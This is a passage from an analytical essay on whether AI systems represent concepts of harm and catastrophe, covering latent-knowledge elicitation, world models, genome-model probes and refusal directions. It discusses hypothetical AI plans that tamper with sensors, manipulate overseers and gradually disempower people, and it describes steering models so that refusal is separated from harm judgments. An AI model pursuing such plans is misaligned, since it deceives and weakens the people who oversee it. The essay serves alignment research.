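5. *Z* matters to the model's loss, because the best output would have been different if *Z* had been different.
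6. Some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks *Z*, and this lowers the model's loss.
7. On this particular input, the same feature gives the model a much lower loss than it would have had if *A* had been the better answer.

In the example of the faked laboratory feed, someone could ask, "Is the feed live?" The question is about something real, the two answers are opposites, and people understand roughly how a recording differs from a live feed. We will assume that the model also understands the words.

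The remaining criteria concern the predictor's loss. Suppose the recording shows a technician dropping a cup at 10:14, and the predictor gives a probability of 0.9 that a cup will fall on screen at 10:14 today. When the cup falls, the loss is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.1. If the feed had been live, almost certainly no cup would have fallen, and the loss would have been −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.3. The prediction is good only because the feed is a recording, so the predictor must have used some feature that tracks whether it is one. If the reporter's answer is that the feed is live, that answer contradicts information the predictor used.

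It is less clear whether the predictor was tracking the container. Christiano and colleagues compare the real situation with "some kind of counterfactual" without specifying which. If the recording would have played whether or not the container had opened, the loss is 0.1 either way, and the good prediction is no evidence that the predictor was tracking the container. But perhaps nobody would have played a recording if the container had stayed closed, in which case the loss would have been 2.3. The evidence would be better if the predictor also had to forecast hospital admissions, which depend on the container regardless of what the feed shows.

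A predictor could therefore know that a feed is false without knowing what it hides. People who learned that the feed was false would still have good reason to reject the plan.

In the pathogen example, the question "Will two million people die within a year?" easily meets the criteria, again assuming that the system understands the words. The system needs an accurate figure for deaths to predict how many workers will be available.

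The question "Would informed people judge this a catastrophe?" is also about something real, namely how people would respond. But a system that predicts only infections and completion dates would predict them equally well whatever people thought of the outcome, so the question fails the criteria about loss. It might meet them if the system also had to predict whether public anger would stop the project. These criteria can therefore give strong evidence that a model knows about the deaths without giving any evidence that it knows they are catastrophic.

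If the planning system has learned only from sensor readings and case counts, and knows no human language, it fails the fourth criterion for every question, including "Are people alive?" It could still know whether people are alive, because Christiano and colleagues say that their criteria are not necessary conditions for knowledge. They also accept that a model might meet all of them and still, intuitively, not know.

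The criterion about language rules out misunderstanding as an explanation for a wrong answer. If a doctor who speaks no Hungarian nods when someone asks in Hungarian whether the patient will recover, the nod isn't evidence of what the doctor knows. The planning system's answers would be equally uninformative, so researchers would need other evidence, such as how well its predictions follow changes in the number of deaths.

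Friedl and colleagues assume shared variables, which also removes this difficulty, because a question in their formal definition is the name of a variable. A system without language would still have to learn which part of its forecast each name refers to.

### Borderline cases

A plain question can be unclear even in a shared language if the model and the people asking describe the world differently. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that describes the world as constantly changing fields. Its overseer asks whether a chair is the same one she was sitting on a minute ago. The researchers want the AI to answer yes, because her explanation for why the chair looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05 is that it is the same chair.

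If someone swapped the chair for a lookalike at 7:05, it is false that it is the same chair and nothing has happened to it. If someone instead replaced it one tiny piece at a time during that minute, people could argue over whether it was still the same chair, but the claim about the cause, that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it, would still be clearly false.

Christiano and colleagues treat a strawberry that an AI makes from scratch in the same way. It may be unclear whether the object counts as a strawberry, but it clearly didn't grow on a strawberry plant. If people keep asking where an ordinary strawberry came from, they eventually reach a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual.

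Asking about causes works less well when people misunderstand the normal cause. Suppose ten people fall ill with influenza after a party, and the overseers' only explanation for such a pattern is miasma. Christiano and colleagues want the AI to say that miasma was present, because something real made them ill together and "miasma" is the overseers' word for it. If a poisoner had instead used the guest list to poison all ten, the AI should say that miasma was not present, even though the overseers would think it was.

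They add that they would never count a failure in this example against a method, because the concept of miasma is too poor for unambiguous statements. In the pathogen release example, the overseers could avoid most of the trouble by asking how many people will be ill next month. If they instead asked whether the air would stay clean, they might get a reassuring answer and approve the plan.

The example of machines in neurons has the same limit. Alice asks Bob to pick a number between 1 and 10, and he says 7. People can explain this choice only as chance, so Christiano and colleagues would accept "randomness" as the answer even if tiny machines in his brain had made him say it. If Alice asks for the capital of France and he says "Paris", people can explain that he knows the answer and is being honest. If a machine has replaced that part of his brain and computes the answer, it is false to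 say that he answered "because he learned the answer in school".

Narrow elicitation would therefore reveal the machines only where they interfere with something people can partly explain. Machines that influenced only seemingly arbitrary choices could go unnoticed, though enough of those choices might decide a close election.

Charlie Steiner, a commenter on the Alignment Research Center's announcement, accepts a narrow approach for judgments that people are basically competent to make. He worries about assuming, until something goes wrong, that people are competent to make every judgment of interest. The miasma example supports this worry, because the overseers have no way to tell that "Will the air stay clean?" is a bad question.

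### Manipulation that leaves every answer reassuring

A woman can easily tell that she has eaten today and that nobody has shot her, but it is much harder for her to tell whether yesterday's conversation changed her values in a way she would have rejected beforehand. Christiano and colleagues imagine that she watches a ten-second advertisement that a brilliant marketer designed to increase the number of paperclips in the world. Five years later, she decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes her time to making them. She is alive and well throughout, the cameras work, and nothing controls her neurons. As far as anyone can tell, she changed her mind after thinking about it.

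Christiano and colleagues accept that narrow elicitation would not detect this. It can separate a history that people understand from everything else, but it puts random events in the same category as clever plans that work for reasons people don't understand. A more ambitious method might report any influence that people would disapprove of, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that the approaches they studied could do this.

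Milder forms of unnoticed influence already exist. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes earlier research in which opinionated writing assistants changed what people wrote and their attitudes afterwards, often without their noticing. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) cites user research in which people perceived some manipulative chatbot behaviour as ordinary help. Changing an attitude during a writing task is far easier than redirecting someone's life, but many of these people would probably have said no if asked whether the assistant was influencing them.

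### Passing the verdict to future people

Christiano and colleagues also need a way to judge distant futures that people today can't evaluate. Their proposal is that each person judges only what happens over the next day or so, and leaves harder questions to someone she trusts, usually herself a day later. In a simplified world without chance, it works as follows:

1. The AI considers many possible plans, each of which leads to a different version of the person tomorrow.
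2. She asks plain questions about these versions and picks the one she would most like to decide for her, called *H*1. For example, she might reject a version who has missed a meal.
3. The AI predicts whom *H*1 would pick in the same way, called *H*2, and continues for many steps.
4. It takes the action that it predicts the last person in the chain would like most.

The people in the chain don't have to meet or even exist, because the AI only predicts their choices. Christiano and colleagues hope each person will be a little wiser than the one before. Eventually one of them might be able to answer questions nobody can answer now, such as whether an alien form of life has moral value.

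Even a small chance of a mistake could add up over many choices. Suppose each daily choice has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an unnoticed mistake that sends the chain permanently in a bad direction. The chance of making no such mistake is about 69% over ten years, but only about 3% over a century. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already run this risk without AI, since their choices today affect what kind of people they will be tomorrow.

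This is a good reply for accidental mistakes, but it doesn't cover deliberate ones. Christiano and colleagues say that subtle manipulation is rare by default because it requires someone to select actions very carefully. An AI that searches through many plans for the one a future person will like most does select them that carefully, and it might find that manipulating her is easier than getting her what she wants.

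Christiano and colleagues propose that someone from a different possible future should judge each future, so that the AI gains nothing by making a future's inhabitants easy to please. But they regard it as a serious complication that the judge and the inhabitants may want different things.

They also suggest countering manipulation by outsiders, such as the paperclip marketer, by averaging the judgments of many possible future versions of the woman. Suppose she could have seen any of a thousand advertisements and has no strong preference about which. Five years later, 999 of the thousand versions think a world full of paperclips is bad, and only the one who saw the marketer's advertisement thinks it is good. If the AI consults only that version, it gets 100% approval for making paperclips. If it averages over all thousand, it gets 0.1%. Nobody has to understand how the advertisement works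 or even notice that it was manipulative.

But the average can be wrong when normal conditions are rare. Suppose people slowly lose their minds in any atmosphere that differs slightly from the one they are used to. An AI that averaged over many possible atmospheres would conclude that madness was the proper result of careful thought. Christiano and colleagues would therefore give more weight to the conditions people have adapted to. The AI would also have to answer questions about things that never happened, such as what the woman would have thought if the marketer had acted differently. The researchers aren't sure a model could do this just because it can answer plain questions about its own forecast.

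The proposal also requires some of the evaluative knowledge that plain questions were meant to make unnecessary, because the AI has to predict which futures people will prefer. Christiano and colleagues don't expect detailed predictions. They think it may be enough for the AI to understand, for example, that future people would be unhappy to find themselves without power. But a planning system whose forecast contains only rates and counts can't predict even that. It could supply facts to someone judging tomorrow, but it couldn't work out what the later people in the chain would choose.

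The Alignment Research Center has not replaced this part of its plan. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher there still favours an AI that keeps its user safe and leaves hard questions to the user's future self. He says the organisation has thought very little about this approach recently and won't be able to test it for years.

### Asking whether things look fine for the normal reason

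In its 2022 note on mechanistic anomaly detection, the Alignment Research Center considers replacing the list of questions with a single test of whether things look fine for the normal reason. Researchers would explain how a predictor comes to predict footage of a safe diamond in cases without tampering, then check whether the same explanation applies to a new case.

Suppose a thief replaces the diamond with an atom-for-atom copy. The footage is the same, and a question about what is on the pedestal might have no useful answer. But the normal explanation is that the atoms stay in place because small disturbances can't move them, and here a very large disturbance happened to leave an identical arrangement. The test would flag the theft even if nobody had thought to ask about copies.

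Vaniver, commenting on the Alignment Research Center's note, objects that people often want good results that come about for unusual reasons, such as a new cure for cancer. A test that rejected everything unusual would reject the cure too. No working version of the test exists, either. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and work on it is mostly paused. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano still expects explanations to help developers reward models according to the causes of what they observe, but he thinks finding explanations at all is probably the main obstacle.

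### Catastrophes that pass every question

Now add a seventh outcome to the example:

- *s*7: The project finishes in fourteen months and nobody is hurt. Over the following decades, people become richer and healthier, but AI systems take over more and more decisions, until people have no real influence over the future and no way to regain it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a milder version, in which the share of national income that goes to human workers falls towards zero, but people may still live well on investments, redistribution or a basic income. The economy thrives by the usual measures. The paper argues that people's inability to direct resources towards what they want would be an enormous loss of human potential, even if life never became worse than it is today.

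In *s*7, nobody dies early and every report is accurate, so it gets the same answers as *s*2 and belongs to *F*. If informed people would judge *s*7 a catastrophe, the two questions in the table are not enough.

The chain of future people might also fail to detect a gradual loss of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes how humanity could lose control through small, often rational decisions to delegate that together weaken people's ability to set goals as well as achieve them. A person comparing two versions of herself tomorrow might have good reason to approve each decision. The test for normal reasons has the same weakness, because it is normal to hand a task to someone who does it better.

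People disagree about how likely this outcome is. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress will be uninterrupted, and discusses one in which people hand over decisions and never challenge the systems that make them. If people would resist, *s*7 is less likely to happen by drift, but a planning system that searches for plans with reassuring answers could still find one that leads to it.

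The obvious fix is to add the question "Do people still have real influence over the future?" *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of meaningful influence and of any realistic means of restoring it, and represents the amount of influence as a number from 0 to 1. Assigning that number requires judging which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. The paper also points out that formal authority could outlast real influence. For example, a parliament might still vote on every law even though AI systems wrote them all and no member could follow the reasons. The answer "Yes, people still vote on the laws" would be true but falsely reassuring to anyone who didn't ask further.

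Rejecting every plan with an unclear answer doesn't solve this problem. It is alarming if nobody can tell whether people are alive, because today that is almost always clear. But it is already unclear how much influence most people have over their economy or government, and people routinely delegate decisions without losing control. A system that rejected unclear answers to this question would also have to reject *s*1 and *s*2, and one that tolerated them could accept *s*7.

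## Whether models trained on physical data form human concepts

The planning system with no concept of catastrophe is imaginary, but many real AI systems predict outcomes without any built-in way to evaluate whether they would be good. Some learn to predict first and are given a goal only afterwards. Others learn from data, such as genomes, that contain no human judgments.

### Separate parts for predicting and scoring

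In reinforcement learning, an agent learns which actions bring it the most reward. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the task in terms of states, actions, a transition function *T*, which gives the next state after an action, and a reward function *R*. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent learns approximations of *T* and *R* and plans with them. Researchers call the learned version of *T* a dynamics model or, more loosely, a world model.

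The same dynamics model can work with any reward function. Suppose the planning system correctly predicts that plan 5 will lead to *s*5 and that a slower plan will lead to *s*2. The table shows how three reward functions would score these outcomes.

| Reward | *s*5: eight months, two million deaths | *s*2: fourteen months, nobody hurt | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus the number of months | −8 | −14 | Plan 5 |
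| Minus the deaths, in millions | −2 | 0 | Slower plan |
| Plus the deaths, in millions | 2 | 0 | Plan 5 |

The forecast is equally accurate in every row. Flipping one sign here turns a system that avoids deaths into one that seeks them, and the dynamics model does not determine which sign is right.

Engineers value a world model's independence from any particular goal. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains that developers can reuse a world model for a new task by changing the goal or the reward function, without teaching it the environment again. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) gives a reason to expect this to work: the many tasks all take place in the same world, under the same physical laws.

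Dreamer 4, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, learned to predict the game before it was trained on rewards. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview whose later versions cover the system, its world model learned from about 2,500 hours of video of people playing. The video included their keyboard and mouse actions but no rewards. The developers then added reward functions for Minecraft tasks, and the agent practised inside the world model's predictions. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds using only recorded experience. Of the two billion parameters in its models, 1.6 billion belong to the dynamics model. The paper's project page adds that a reward model learned to recognise success even in scenes generated by the world model. With a different reward function, the developers could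 have used the same world model to train an agent to throw its diamonds into lava.

*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) trains a world model without any reward. The model turns each camera image into a latent state and learns to predict later latent states from earlier ones and the actions in between. A person then supplies an image of the goal, such as a four-legged robot at the far end of a maze. The planner looks for actions that minimize ‖*ẑ* − *g*‖², where *g* is the latent state for the goal image and *ẑ* is the state the model predicts at the end of the plan. An outcome's score therefore depends on which image the person chose. In principle, this has the same weakness as the SmartVault, since a plan that only made the camera show the goal would score as well as one that reached it.

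The model has several levels, each predicting further ahead than the one below. The top level makes a rough plan, and its predicted states become subgoals for the next level down. In the maze, using three levels raised the success rate from 18% to 73%. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) adds a separately trained planner to 30 finished models of this kind and leaves the models unchanged, so even the method of choosing actions can change without affecting the predictions.

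A world model limits what any score can take into account. Zhang and colleagues trained probes to recover features of the scene from each level. The probes could recover the ant's position at every level, but its body pose was harder to recover at higher levels. In another environment, the higher levels lost information about the position of an object that sometimes jumped to a random place. The researchers attribute this to training, which encourages each level to keep what it can predict over its own timescale and drop the rest. They saw little of this loss in tasks where a robot moves objects, because the features of those scenes change at more similar speeds.

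The most predictable features of an outcome may not be the most important. It is hard to predict a year ahead whether a container will leak in a particular week, so the top level of a planning system built this way might discard the container's state and keep the completion date. Two plans that differed only in whether the container leaked would then have the same latent state at that level, and no reward function applied there could distinguish them. The lower levels might still represent the leak, but their subgoals would have been set without that information.

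*Reinforcement Learning* points out that when developers train a large language model on its own simulated experience, the same model is both the world model, which predicts outcomes, and the policy, which chooses actions. A reward function is not itself a concept of catastrophe, since it can rank every outcome, for example by distance from the end of a maze, without marking any as a disaster.

### Lethality in a genome model

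Evo 2 is a model trained to predict the next letter in nucleotide sequences, the strings of letters that make up DNA and RNA. It received no human language. If something in such a model tracked how deadly a virus is, that might look like a first step towards a concept of harm.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested whether a linear probe could predict how deadly a virus is from Evo 2's activations. They measured deadliness by median lethal dose, the amount of a virus needed to kill half of a group of test animals within a set time, so a lower dose means a deadlier virus. They collected 369 records for influenza A in mice, fitted the probe on 37 of them, and tested it on the other 332.

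Evo 2's best layer gave a correlation of 0.46 between predicted and measured values, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. This was 77% higher than the best result on the same test from LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, a text model with the same number of layers and activation size that had not trained on nucleotide sequences. The text model's best correlation was therefore about 0.26.

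A correlation of 0.46 means that the probe accounts for about a fifth of the variation in lethal dose (0.46² ≈ 0.21). Wei and colleagues call this relatively high, though they describe the model's overall capabilities as currently limited. A probe with thousands of adjustable weights can fit almost any 37 labels, but it can't do well on 332 new records by luck alone, so Evo 2's activations contain something related to lethality. That information may be less specific than lethality itself, because related strains tend to have similar lethal doses, and a model that merely recognised families of strains could score above zero.

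People supplied most of what makes this a result about lethality. Experimenters infected the mice and counted the deaths, and Wei and colleagues chose the median lethal dose as the quantity to predict. The probe computes *w*·*h* + *b*, where *h* is the list of activations and *w* and *b* are fitted to the labels. If the researchers had reversed the sign of every label, the same method would have produced a probe for mildness with a correlation of the same size. The researchers also supplied the judgment that a deadly virus is bad. Someone choosing a vaccine strain might use the same numbers to find a mild one.

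On the conceptual reading, the probe is no evidence that Evo 2 knows that anything is catastrophic. Even on the factual reading, it is weak evidence. Unlike the planning system, Evo 2 doesn't need to track deaths to predict well. Nucleotide sequences don't record infections in mice, and Evo 2 could predict the next letter equally well if nobody had ever infected a mouse. It has probably learned some feature of the sequences that correlates with lethality in the laboratory.

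A probe can find information in a model without showing that the model uses it. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) trained probes on one language model to predict whether its answers to reasoning problems would be right, then applied them to other models. The probes were correct 66% of the time, slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. But the models made little use of this information, since removing the part of the activations that the probes relied on changed only 1.5% of their answers in one test and 5.5% in another.

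### The dispute over natural abstractions

Evo 2 shows that prediction can produce features that people find meaningful, but researchers disagree about how widely this holds. Wentworth thinks the natural abstraction hypothesis is probably true, and he reads Yudkowsky as rejecting it. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he treats this as the one difference between their otherwise similar views of AI. When he assumes the hypothesis is false and keeps the rest of his views, he reaches conclusions close to Yudkowsky's, including that near-certain doom is a reasonable forecast.

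In one step of that forecast, an AI with alien concepts might try to keep humans around, but use its own version of "human". It could replace us with something that fitted this version and needed fewer resources. It would then have caused a catastrophe while correctly predicting, in its own terms, that humans would survive.

Yudkowsky worries most about reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on who is using them. He thinks most people don't notice this because they project the boundary onto the world. Asked for examples, another commenter offered "appealing" as a concept that depends on its user and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as ones that don't. Someone objected that "marriage" does depend on its user, since after a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce, a priest may hold that the couple were never married while other people will think they were.

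"Catastrophe" seems partly reflective too. The number of people who die in *s*5 is a fact about the environment, but how the loss of a culture compares with the loss of lives depends on what people care about. Another commenter argues that human values are generally reflective because people care about their own experiences, such as pain and delight, and want some control over their own futures. By contrast, a robot that only tries to reduce the amount of blue in the world has a goal that hardly refers to the robot itself.

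One objection in the same discussion is that if different internals were enough to prevent understanding, two people with different brains should have the same trouble. The reply is that human brains share nearly the same design, whereas an AI would differ in its design, sensors and actuators. A second objection, which is harder to answer, comes from a commenter who expects he could learn to predict what an extraterrestrial species values without using any of the mental machinery he uses to reflect on himself. Human internals are also part of the environment that an outside observer can learn about.

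This objection seems right about models that observe people or learn about them from human writing, but it gives much less reason to expect human values in a model like Evo 2. If a concept's boundary depends on human reactions and the training data contain none, the model has nothing to learn that boundary from.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent the world more similarly as they grow more capable, even when one network learns from images and another from text. They suggested that the networks were converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

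One of their measures compares each example's nearest neighbours in two models. For each of 1,024 captioned pictures, they find the ten other pictures that a vision model represents most similarly, and the ten other captions that a language model represents most similarly to that picture's caption. If three of those captions belong to the ten pictures, the overlap is 0.3. Unrelated models would average about 10/1,023, or 0.01. Other measures, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), compare the pattern of similarities among all the examples at once.

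Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can look more alike for two reasons that don't reflect real similarity. Larger models usually have more numbers in each representation, which raises similarity scores like CKA even for unrelated models. They also usually have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so larger models get more chances of a high score.

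To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that each picture had a random one, and recalculated the best match each time. They set the new zero point at the score that random pairings exceed only about 5% of the time. For example, if the zero point is 0.4, a raw score of 0.5 becomes (0.5 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) ≈ 0.17.

Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction lowered the correlation between the CKA score and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. Most other global measures also lost their trend with ability. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. More capable language models matched the vision models more closely on which examples were neighbours, but not on how far apart those examples were.

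Later work in 2026 disputes parts of this. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) linked all the examples into a single network with the smallest possible total length. Models increasingly agreed on these links too, so the paper concludes that convergence is not just local. The trend weakened when the lengths of the links also had to match. But *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that about 88% of the shared links joined an example to its nearest neighbour, so this test mostly repeats the local one.

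Shi and colleagues also question the correction. In one family of language models, correcting the best match among all layers changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its direction after the correction. They conclude that the question of global convergence remains open.

Shi and colleagues discuss an earlier study, *Back into Plato's Cave*, in which the overlap between models' nearest neighbours collapsed on larger sets of examples unless the number of neighbours also grew. They attribute this at least partly to the test getting stricter, because the ten nearest neighbours are much closer in a larger set. Two models might both place a picture of a spaniel near other dogs but differ in which dogs are nearest.

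Usama and Chang compared trained language models with untrained ones, which had random weights. The untrained models were more alike, with an average CKA of 0.864 against 0.612. Gröger and colleagues found CKA scores to be inflated, but neighbour overlap was also higher for the untrained models, at 0.592 against 0.435. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity comes from shared architecture and that training makes models less alike. Their trained models were also much more alike in the layers that take in a problem (0.875) than in the later layers that produce an answer (0.274).

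This result is a strong reason not to treat a high similarity score as a sign that models have learned the same things. It is less of a problem for comparisons of pictures and captions. Usama and Chang's models all read the same text, whereas a vision model and a language model receive different inputs. Shared architecture alone does not easily explain why a picture and its caption should have the same neighbours.

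### Physical concepts and evaluative ones

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) provide the evidence closest to the SmartVault's predictor in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*. They built world models for five simulated tasks, including moving through a maze and handling a rope, and gave them different fixed vision systems. The predictors of most of these models grew more alike as they trained. The similarity usually fell at the start of training and then often recovered, so it was not simply inherited from the vision systems. When the researchers joined layers from two predictors with a small adapter, several of the combined models still planned well. However, a model whose vision system used ResNet, an older kind of architecture, stayed different throughout.

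Models that learn to predict the same physical events can develop similar representations, within limits set by their design. This gives some reason to expect that a capable model of an epidemic will have one feature that tracks infection and another that tracks how many people are alive, whatever data it started from. Such features help with many predictions. A reporter would then have these features to translate when asked "How many people will die?"

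Nothing similar pushes a model towards the concept of catastrophe, because information about how people would judge an outcome doesn't help a model predict how a virus spreads. The model may even group together outcomes that people would judge very differently. In sensor data, *s*4, where falsified tests hide contaminated water, could be very close to *s*2, where the water is clean. A vaccination campaign and a deliberate infection may involve similar movements of people and needles. Two models could agree perfectly on which outcomes are close to each other without either separating the catastrophes from the rest.

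The tests of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis can't settle this either, because their data contain a great deal of human judgment. People wrote the text that the language models learned from, and they chose what to photograph and how to caption it. If language and vision models agreed on which outcomes were terrible, they might both have learned it from us. A fairer test would measure agreement on evaluative concepts between a language model and a model like Evo 2, but it would require examples that both could take as input.

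Physical data can include people's reactions without including any language. Suppose the planning system learns from sensors that record traffic, hospital visits and crowds. People flee from some events and not others, so the system may need a feature that predicts when they will flee. That feature would be closer to human values than anything in Evo 2, because the events it covers would depend on what people fear.

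However well the system learned to predict alarm, it would still err where people's actual verdicts do. It would class *s*4, where falsified tests reassure people, and *s*6, where nobody is left to react, as outcomes that cause no alarm.

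## Concepts of harm in language models and whether they guide action

A model trained only on sensor data or genomes may never form a concept of catastrophe. A language model very likely has one, because it learns from text in which people often call things cruel, unfair or disastrous. It is less clear whether the model applies this concept to the results of its own actions, and whether that affects how it acts.

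### The genie that knows but doesn't care

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines the Outcome Pump, a device that makes events turn out in whatever way scores best on a function its user defines. The user's mother is inside a burning building, and the user asks for her to end up far from its centre. Throwing her out of the building would satisfy the request. The device also has a regret button, and the function gives an enormous penalty to any future in which the user presses it. A burning beam crushes the user as they reach for the button, and this outcome scores very well because the button is never pressed. The SmartVault's plan with the screen gets its good rating in much the same way, by preventing a bad rating.

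In 2013, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit where Yudkowsky works, argued that an AI could understand what its user meant and still not act on it. His phrase for this was "the genie knows, but doesn't care", and he was answering the objection that any machine intelligent enough to be dangerous would understand its user's meaning. Programmers have to write the first version of an AI before anyone fully understands human values. That version may improve itself until it understands those values better than people do, but it will still pursue the goal it started with. Telling it to adopt better values once it understands them doesn't help, because the programmers don't know how to express "better values" in code.

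By 2023, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 could answer ethical questions sensibly and usually did what people meant. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that this should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. He doesn't claim that they expected AI to misunderstand human values. His argument depends on separating three achievements:

- Understanding: the system has an accurate model of what people value.
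- Value identification: people have a function that they can use to find out how good or bad any outcome is.
- Motivation: the system acts on that function.

Barnett thinks MIRI expected both value identification and motivation to be difficult, and that GPT-4 had come close to achieving value identification at the level of an average person. In his view, developers could soon ask such a model whether an outcome is good or bad and use its answers as an adequate "human value function". A system could understand human values perfectly and still not give people a usable function, because it might lie or stay silent.

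In the notation used earlier, this function is *E*. But an Arbital passage that Barnett quotes specifies a function that takes a purely physical description of the universe and outputs its value. GPT-4 takes text, as Barnett acknowledges, so someone or something must first translate the physical facts into words. His evidence is about *E* and doesn't show whether anyone can build *t*, the translation from a predictor's latent state.

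Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thinks the difficulty is in shaping its preferences, and that complex values make this harder because there is more to get right. Others asked whether GPT-4 removes the extra difficulty, since a short piece of code could now have an AI ask GPT-4 what is good. One critic replied that equally short code could have it dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers, which nobody would regard as progress. Someone else objected that a person on the phone doesn't know the situation and thinks too slowly, whereas a language model inside the system would share the system's picture of the world.

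The objection about the phone call is directly relevant to the unconnected case. If the same network forecasts outcomes and contains *E*, no separate process has to pass the forecast to *E*. But a network can do both without ever using *E* to evaluate its forecasts, like the imagined reporter that never computed *E*(*t*(*z*)).

Another commenter asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and has none of its own, given how little researchers knew about what motivates a model. VojtaKovarik, who largely shares MIRI's view, was willing to say that current models do care about people's preferences. He doubted whether much more powerful models would do so reliably, for example when they search far harder for ways to achieve a goal.

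Barnett's argument is good evidence that the no-concept case doesn't describe capable language models, but it doesn't show which of the other three cases does.

Carlsmith, who wrote *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* shortly before starting a job at Anthropic, thinks that learning a concept early makes it more likely, though not certain, that the concept will shape what a language model wants. Language models learn what honesty and harmlessness are early in their development, so later training can build on those concepts. By contrast, natural selection could not make humans care directly about their genetic fitness, because until recently humans had no concept of it.

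He also thinks that safety depends mostly on whether a model rejects dangerous actions, which it can do without sharing every human value. He compares such a model to an image classifier that makes some mistakes no person would make but is still reliable enough to use. On this view, a planning system with a rather strange concept of catastrophe could still be safe, as long as the concept covered the dangerous plans the system actually encountered and led it to reject them.

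### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. A model could learn which requests to refuse without any broader grasp of harm. Researchers can test whether a model has done this by looking at its activations.

Researchers often look for a model's concept of harm by comparing its average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Subtracting the harmless average, *m*₀, from the harmful average, *m*₁, gives a direction in activation space, *d* = *m*₁ − *m*₀. How far a new activation lies along *d* measures how strongly the model represents the request as harmful. To test whether the model uses this information, researchers can add a multiple of *d* to its activations and see what changes, a technique called steering.

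Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent harmfulness and refusal internally as two different directions. Steering along the harmfulness direction could make a model interpret a harmless instruction as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to make it refuse without changing its judgment of whether the instruction was harmful. In some cases, a model complied with a harmful instruction but still represented it internally as harmful. A detector built on that representation did as well as or better than Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text.

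A model that represents an instruction as harmful and carries it out anyway seems to show disregard, but the harmfulness direction may track something narrower than a judgment that people would be badly hurt, such as resemblance to requests in safety training. The causal evidence also varies between models. In a later test, reported in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), steering along a harm direction reversed 33% of a Qwen model's judgments and, at first, 23% of a Llama model's. It reversed none of the Llama model's judgments in a stricter test that compared it with equally strong steering in random directions.

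### When moral concepts and refusal develop

Developers train a chat model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict a vast amount of text. In post-training, it learns to behave like an assistant, usually by imitating good answers and then receiving rewards for answers that people or other models prefer. If a model acquires moral concepts in pretraining but learns to refuse requests only in post-training, its refusals may use only part of what it already represents.

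Reblitz-Richardson examined this in OLMo-3-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes copies from many points in the model's training. Reblitz-Richardson derived three directions for moral concepts by comparing activations on moral and neutral texts in three collections, including a set of fables. These directions span what Reblitz-Richardson calls a moral subspace. The refusal direction came from comparing requests the model refuses with requests it accepts.

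The cosine between two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. After only 1,000 steps of pretraining, the moral subspace had a cosine of 0.869 with its form at the end of pretraining. By the end, it was 0.999. The refusal direction after post-training had a cosine of only 0.155 with the nearest equivalent in the pretrained model, an angle of about 81 degrees. That cosine is about twice what chance would explain, so the pretrained model had at most a weak forerunner of refusal.

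The 0.999 figure compares the moral subspace at the end of pretraining with its final pretrained form, so it is bound to be high. The refusal figure of 0.155 compares the model before and after post-training. Over post-training, the moral subspace turned by about 40 degrees, giving a cosine of 0.757. Comparing 0.757 with 0.155 is fairer and still supports the conclusion that post-training mostly keeps the moral subspace and builds refusal largely anew.

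A direction that separates moral texts from neutral ones may also show only that the model recognises moral subject matter. A simple probe recovered this kind of content with 100% accuracy at every stage tested, which suggests that the distinction is easy to draw. Deciding whether *s*4, with its contaminated water and falsified tests, is worse than *s*2 is much harder.

Reblitz-Richardson tested what refusal depends on, using 42 pairs of closely matched requests that led the model to opposite moral judgments. The method, called patching, copies part of the model's internal state from its run on one request into its run on the other. The experiment measured how far this moved the model towards a different judgment and a different decision about refusing. The table shows the effect of copying only the part of the state that lies along a limited number of moral directions, as a share of the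 effect of copying everything.

| Moral directions copied | Share of the effect on judgment | Share of the effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

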